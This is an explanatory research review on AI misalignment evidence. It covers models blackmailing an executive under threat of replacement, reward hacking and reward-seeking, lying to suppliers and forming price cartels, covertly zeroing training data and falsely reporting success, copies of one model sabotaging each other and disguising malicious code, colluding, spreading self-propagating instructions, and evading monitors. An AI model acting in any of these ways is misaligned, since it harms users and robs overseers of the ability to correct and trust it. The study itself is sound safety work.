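In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used training documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but never demonstrated it. Training on these documents could make reward hacking more or less common. They describe the work as preliminary. If the effect holds up, public writing about misbehaving AI could influence later models trained on it.

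The text around a training example also affects what a model learns from it. In a 2025 experiment on inoculation prompting, Anthropic trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on software tests, using prompts that asked for the cheating. The model didn't learn to cheat. A likely explanation is that the request accounts for the behaviour, so the model learns to cheat when asked and not as a general habit.

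### Scams and honesty in a simulated business

Anthropic found a similar side effect in one of its released models. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. The model negotiates with suppliers and other agents, some of which try to cheat it.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the document that Anthropic published with that model in May 2026, quotes the company on a side effect of training the previous model, Opus 4.7. Training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8. In a simulation, the new model didn't misbehave in the same ways, but it made less money because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

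This is unusually direct evidence that two dimensions of safety interact in a released model. Training that helped with security apparently harmed alignment, and both effects weakened when Anthropic removed that training. However, the quoted passage gives no rates, and the two models differ in other ways. The training also combined lessons about scammers with practice at hard bargaining. The bargaining practice could have taught the model to lie, in which case Anthropic might be able to drop it and keep the lessons about scammers.

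Results outside the simulation partly fit the same explanation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent, but somewhat less robust in several areas, including prompt injection. In one honesty test cited in the review, Opus 4.8 reported one kind of data error 94% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.7. On one measure of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 0.26% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of the time against Opus 4.7.

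The reviewer strongly suspects that the missing training also explains the weaker resistance to hidden instructions, but the passage from Anthropic links the missing training only to scams and poor deals. A general increase in gullibility should also have affected computer use and browser use alike, yet the review describes poor results when the model operates a whole computer and much better ones when it uses a web browser. Anthropic says that its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the company pays too little attention to the decline in computer use.

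Removing the training didn't eliminate the bad behaviour. In separate business simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs, and Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, did so in 9 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

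It isn't clear why the behaviour returned. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical, but these results don't show whether the later models received it. Those models may also have treated the simulation as a game, since it is easy to recognise.

The reasons a model gives for behaving well may also matter. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* observes that when Opus 4.8 declined to join a cartel, it seemed to fear a penalty, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model that avoids price-fixing only because it expects punishment might fix prices if it thought it would go unpunished.

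### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies to study the same kind of misconduct under tighter control. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled a fictional firm's email. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him.

The researchers varied whether Kyle planned to replace the agent that day and whether the agent had a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the firm's new direction. They tested all four combinations. No model misbehaved when both features were absent, but either one alone was enough to produce misconduct in some models.

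With both features present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office. The researchers deliberately closed off honest alternatives, for example by implying that employees had failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody else on the board could be reached. When they asked Claude to decide first whether the situation was a test, it misbehaved less in runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The comparison between versions is more informative because the researchers changed only the circumstances, not the models. A harmless instruction to pursue a goal can contribute to blackmail when the goal meets an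 obstacle.

### Advice to other people

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated how training could prevent this. They worked mostly with experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used three tests in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time on average.

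Researchers first trained the model on cases like the tests. They used Claude to write thousands of situations in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only responses that avoided the unethical option. After training on about 10,000 of these, the model still misbehaved 15% of the time.

Next they improved the responses by adding an instruction that encouraged the model to consider rules, honesty and human authority. They removed the instruction before training on the responses. The model avoided the unethical option in both the old and new examples, but the new responses gave more ethical reasons. The misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

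A third set of training examples was much less like the tests. In these, a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice, for example about a goal that would be easier to reach by evading oversight. Claude had no tools and took no action itself. The table shows the results, with the amount of training text in tokens.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
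| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. It also generalised better. On a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall misalignment score, while training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misalignment.

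Claude produced each training example by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the advice did little by itself to reduce misconduct.

Training an agent to behave well in the exact situations used for testing can also hide a problem, because the test score improves but becomes a worse guide to how the agent behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests, and it almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

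Sonnet 4.5's good score may have a second explanation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' inner workings, reports that the model seemed perfectly aligned in Anthropic's tests but had recognised that they were tests. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could plausibly have made the tests easier to recognise, though neither the talk nor the training experiments establish this.

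### Whether good habits last

Companies usually train models in several stages, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with documents instead of conversations. They trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

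They then trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. The versions that had first learned from the documents stayed ahead of the one that hadn't.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on large amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. Midtraining on documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. It also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where documents about aligned and misaligned AI produced similar scores.

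The two companies used different documents, models and later training, and any of these could explain why their results disagree. Anthropic's reinforcement learning consisted of tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which would tend to preserve good behaviour learned from the documents, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training may have had nothing to do with ethics. Training on Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's procedure, and on OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's, would help to separate these explanations.

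Reinforcement learning alone can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. According to OpenAI, the training improved results on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas it hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

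Anthropic found a narrower benefit while investigating why its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. One concern was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. The investigators found no single root cause, but the behaviour didn't become more common during the training runs they examined, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

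### Stories and graders as explanations

Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of their result to a gap in earlier training. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 models to be harmless mostly through ordinary conversations, without tools. The researchers suggest that when such a model was put in charge of a company's email, it drew on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction in which AIs turn against people, and continued the story as one of those AIs would.

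In one experiment, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, even though the weights were identical. The effects of its safety training apparently depended partly on the model playing a character called Claude. Even after further training, models answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what "you" believe.

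A company can't list every situation an agent will meet, but if this account is right, it can teach the agent a character whose behaviour carries over to new ones. The account also fits inoculation prompting, where a few words change what an example implies about the character. Kutasov and colleagues tested the converse case by placing an instruction to stop at nothing before responses that were still ethical. Training on these reduced misconduct further.

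A second explanation is that reinforcement learning may select for what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning the signs of disease. A reward-seeking model can look well behaved throughout training and then act differently when it expects a different grader or none.

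*Physics of RL* suggests why this habit might become more common than others. Training reinforces patterns of reasoning that go with high scores, and a pattern that works on every task is practised more often than one that works on a single task.

Suppose an agent trains for 40 rounds, and a habit's odds double each time it earns more than the agent's usual approach. Carefully checking invoices starts at odds of 1 to 10, and guessing what the grader wants starts at 1 to 1,000,000. If all 40 rounds involve invoices, careful checking becomes the usual approach after four doublings, and guessing has no advantage after that. If the rounds instead involve 40 different kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, the odds of each of those habits double only once. Guessing what the grader wants helps with every task, so its odds double every round and exceed 1 to 1 after twenty rounds.

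*Physics of RL* uses a more detailed toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The boundary between conditions where it dominates and conditions where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability of reward-seeking can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor. This result comes from a simulation and doesn't show that any released model has crossed the boundary.

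*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's starting point affects what later training strengthens. One of its themes is that common habits become more common, because they come up more often during training and so have more chances to be rewarded. This could explain why documents used early in a model's training have lasting effects, provided the later training rewards the same behaviour.

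The two explanations seem to conflict on whether training should be varied. Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied safety training. In one experiment, they added tool descriptions and more complicated standing instructions to ordinary chat tasks. The tools were never useful, but the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The toy model, by contrast, implies that more variety favours reward-seeking.

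Both could be right. If graders reliably reward good conduct, a model that has learned good principles and one that has learned to please graders will behave the same way in training, and varied tasks will improve both models' test scores. The two would behave differently when a grader makes mistakes or is absent. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it, so a developer would still have to fix those tasks.

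### Released models in staged conflicts

The newer training has greatly reduced blackmail in the original tests, but researchers can still find other misconduct when they look for it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed released models in new simulations and ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one test, the model worked at an AI company and was responsible for a training experiment it had previously objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run, then admitted the change when its manager asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but several often did so openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

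Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a model's rate of secret interference. The 95% interval for Gemini is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a rate of about 14%. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but interfered in five runs, compared with two for Opus 4.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by repeatedly adjusting it while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so it may expose some models' weaknesses better than others'.

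A fraud scenario shows why reducing one kind of failure might increase another. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 to his own account. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading notice and deleted the record of the payment at his request. In another, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed information from the laptop to a lawyer. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

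A developer who trained the model to take fraud more seriously would want more refusals, as in the second run, but might also get more unauthorised warnings, as in the third. Lynch and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. An experiment would have to count the two behaviours separately, because a single score for helping with fraud would improve if either became more common.

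## Experiments with groups of agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, and a team can fail in ways that none of its members would alone. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But researchers have mostly studied safety in groups of two to 80 agents.

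### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete or to check one another.

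Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination with a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian drivers do. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, although either rule works if everyone follows it.

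As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark where agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Each agent gains by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all catch more. The best of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

Hammond and colleagues take their example of collusion from German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing software in 2017. In markets with two competitors, the software raised margins by 28%, which the researchers consider strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Such software is much simpler than a language model.

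Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures that come from incompetence or weak security, so some group failures don't fit any of these three types.

### Teams of identical agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on all three, mostly with copies of a single Claude model. In one, teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, but how the agents worked together differed by model. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 code changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them, often because the changes clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided clashes by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes.

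Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, which was harmless. In another experiment, agents competed for space in a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, and many began submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent tested alone might have used the same tactic without causing any trouble.

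Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right option was given to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time.

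Working as a group brought no clear gain in a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to examine 15 open-source projects. It compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. However, the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, and about half of the group's finds were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable for the same amount of computation. (The rounded figures work out at about five flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the independent agents.)

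This suggests that when the work divides easily, a criminal with a large team of agents may gain little beyond the extra computation. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can tell the others what kind of flaw to look for.

### A fight over one codebase

Anthropic tested conflict between agents by asking three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Each group had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

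All the models soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. Some of these agents locked their rivals out first and restored access later. In several trials, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent writing in Rust looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A truce ended the sabotage but didn't necessarily give the users what they wanted. In many of the successful trials, agents also asked a person to intervene, which is probably the best response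 to contradictory instructions.

The agents were copies of one model, and a truce might be harder to reach with another company's agent. They also had enough access to lock each other out, and a harness with tighter permissions would have prevented some of the sabotage. Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a separate security test, so a model that reaches a truce with its own copies can still be dangerous to others.

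Anthropic found collusion in a simulated market as well. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competition between sellers with equal costs can produce them too. Prices that stay well above cost would be stronger evidence.

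### Organisations that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of its copies to test whether well-behaved agents catch each other's lapses.

In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each request was based on a business problem that a real company had tried to solve in a way that led US regulators to take action. One request was for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, which the lender Countrywide had tried to do through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the team was a group of programmers. They built a news recommender in one task, where false stories drew more views, and in the other a system for deciding which hospital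 patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more for the business than the single model but behaved less ethically. A language model scored the ethics of the proposals using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. The single model refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but excluding them only narrowed the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 for the teams and 0.72 for the single model on a scale from 0 to 1.

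Judging by the records, there seem to be two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, so an agent that prepared financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was fair. Agents that raised ethical concerns often couldn't change the result, because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one trial of a news recommender, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced version itself. Adding reviewers didn't close the gap.

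Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams differed from the single model, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business gain, Opus 4.1 | Ethics loss, Opus 4.1 | Business gain, Opus 4.5 | Ethics loss, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

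With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost vanished in two of the three settings. The teams' business advantage vanished too, which is unsurprising because the tasks were designed to reward unethical choices. In the third setting, the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same. A developer who tested only a single agent would have seen the improvement but missed that teams still behaved worse.

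GPT models mostly showed no gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini followed the teamwork procedures poorly. Shen and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings. Their results support that claim but don't show that teams of agents generally behave worse than single agents.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

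The experiments above took place in closed simulations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead put six agents on the chat service Discord and gave each its own email account, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to break the agents.

The main report describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information and got stuck in loops that wasted computing power. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

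The agents passed unsafe practices and a libellous claim to one another, but in another case they coordinated in response to suspicious requests. They also resisted some attacks, including a malicious instruction broadcast to the group and a request to help forge an email.

This study is good evidence that such failures can occur with real tools and real people. It can't show how often they occur, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which cases to describe. People also started most of the agents' actions, so many of the failures involved one agent and one person. The study therefore provides less evidence about what agents do to each other when left alone.

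### A warning that stopped ideas from spreading

Bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent could turn one failure into many. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested how easily this happens. They call an idea a mind virus if agents that adopt it also pass it on. They searched for effective ones by having a language model repeatedly rewrite messages and keeping those that spread best.

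In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. One of them had instructions to spread an idea by private message, either a fairly harmless one, such as a love of whales, or a harmful one, such as the supremacy of AI over people. The harmless ideas spread more easily. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were among the models that adopted AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 didn't. In the Gemini groups, some agents that adopted the idea wrote files to preserve it, but agents sent commands to probe the network in only one trial in 20.

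A second experiment tested longer chains of infection. Two agents met briefly, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. An infected agent then met a new one. The researchers also tried messages that made agents act, for example by deleting a user's files or running an unknown program. Agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. If an agent infects a share p of those it meets, the message spreads once each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, so at 55% two meetings are enough.

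However, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all infections. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop messages that could overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Agents with a task were also harder to infect than idle ones. The same methods failed to produce a successful mind virus on a simulated social network, and the team found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

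This is encouraging, particularly because the warning is so easy to add. It is less clear whether it would stop a more determined attacker. Extra wording in the prompt did little against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, although those used hidden instructions instead of open persuasion. Anderson points out that influence could also spread through subtle associations in text, which would be much harder to filter.

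### Cooperation without collusion

Developers want agents that cooperate without colluding and resist exploitation without becoming aggressive, and the same training can affect all of these behaviors. Anderson describes how different ways of training agents to work in groups could go wrong. If a whole team shares a reward, its members may learn to defer to each other, even when the others are misbehaving. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents played an important part in a 2026 incident where its agents coordinated without permission. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could teach it to take credit for others' work. Competition could teach agents to exploit rivals, as Claude did in the Vending-Bench business simulation. An agent trained to resist pressure from rivals may also resist correction by people.

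Suppose the invoice agent gets tips about cheaper suppliers from other firms' agents. An honest tip saves €10 and a false one costs €500. If 1% of tips are false, an agent that believes them all gains €4.90 per tip on average. If 5% are false, it loses €15.50. Believing every tip pays only when fewer than about 2% are false, so the right amount of trust depends on which other agents are in the market.

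Anthropic makes a similar point with the hiring task and a second test, in which one of four sources sometimes lied. Making an agent more trusting across the board helps it use the decisive fact a colleague holds, but also makes it more likely to believe the liar, and making it less trusting has the opposite effects. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can apparently learn whom to trust.

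### Tests with one agent and tests with many

A test with a single agent can't answer these questions, because the agent has nobody to collude or fight with. Testers can script the other participants, as Anthropic did with its lying source, and measure how one agent responds. But scripted participants don't react, so such a test wouldn't reproduce the escalation in the codebase experiment, where each agent's defence provoked the next attack. Agrawal and colleagues' result on correction also shows that agents that behave well separately may not behave well as a group.

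Testers can't easily cover every combination of agents. Ten models can form 55 pairs and 220 groups of three, counting those with copies of the same model, before a tester varies their tools or instructions. A firm also can't freely test its agent with those of its suppliers and customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. They list group evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

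Developers publish very few tests of agents in groups. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in the system cards that accompany new models: some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and the competitive version of Vending-Bench. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds that developers' risk reports commonly rely on tests done before deployment, but a model that starts out largely benign could develop dangerous motivations during deployment and spread them. A test for this was still being prepared in September, when *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* described work with AISI researchers on measuring several ways misalignment could spread.

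## Records of agents in everyday use

When an invoice-processing agent pays the wrong account, the firm using it may hear about the mistake from an unpaid supplier. The vendor that built the agent has a log of the steps behind the payment, and the company that runs the model received the text for each step as a separate request. Measuring how often the agent fails would require all of these records, but each party usually sees only its own. Outside researchers see less. They rely on what companies publish, traces that agents leave on public websites, and limited access inside a few AI companies.

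### Thirty agents and what their makers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. An agent had to work mostly by itself, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, change things outside itself and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a public product for general use, so the index leaves out agents that can only write code. Finally, the agent had to be popular, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or have joined one of several safety or transparency schemes.

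Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as which models it uses and whether a user can stop it, and a second person checked each entry. They didn't test the agents. Eight of the fields concern safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. In the table, autonomy runs from L1, where the user makes the decisions, to L5, where the agent works alone and the user only watches.

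| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business agents | 13 | L1–L2 during set-up, L3–L5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Browser and business agents tend to work more independently than chat assistants, yet their makers publish less about safety. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 of the agents at frontier levels of autonomy, and nine of them had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

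A company with an empty entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Some of the other companies may have good results that they haven't published, but customers can't use unpublished results to choose between agents. The index also can't show whether disclosure is improving, because the 2024 edition used different criteria and only nine fields stayed the same. It doesn't cover any agents released in 2026.

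### How long agents run and how often people step in

A developer can learn much more from its own product's records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from whole sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million individual actions by agents that customers built on its models.

A turn lasts from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 25 minutes. By January 2026, one in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes. That figure then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The earlier rise was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

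At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start. The most common reasons for interrupting concerned the quality of the work more than danger. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

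Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Oversight therefore depends partly on the agent's judgement of when it needs help, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for it.

Among customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were part of tests or reliably connect single actions into sessions. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where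 people can check an agent's work fairly easily by running the code, so supervision may be quite different in other fields, such as bookkeeping.

### What an approval is worth

These approval figures describe an older version of the product. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that an automatic classifier decides whether a command is safe to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* argues that manual review can become a habit, and reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

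The 97% figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure attention, a tester must plant commands that a reviewer should refuse. The software vendor Hyrax reports that Anthropic did this. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

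If a person also checked every command that the classifier let through, and missed dangerous commands independently of the classifier, the share of dangerous commands that ran would fall only from 11% to 9.5%.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Approval may work better when an agent asks rarely and about something large. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

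Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, so outside researchers need to replicate the result. If it also holds for bookkeeping, the employee who approves sixty payments at a time would miss most of the forged ones.

### Forty-four incidents and tens of thousands

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 cases that METR has collected so far, both for that report and since. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

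METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share of the public cases is weak evidence of how its agents compare with others, since a company that published nothing would have had none.

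No agent on the list of known incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that managed it would be less likely to appear on the list. METR can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't report.

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to hijack websites, avoid monitors or escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The total covers both tests and real use, and includes failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes weren't known to have caused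 real-world harm.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

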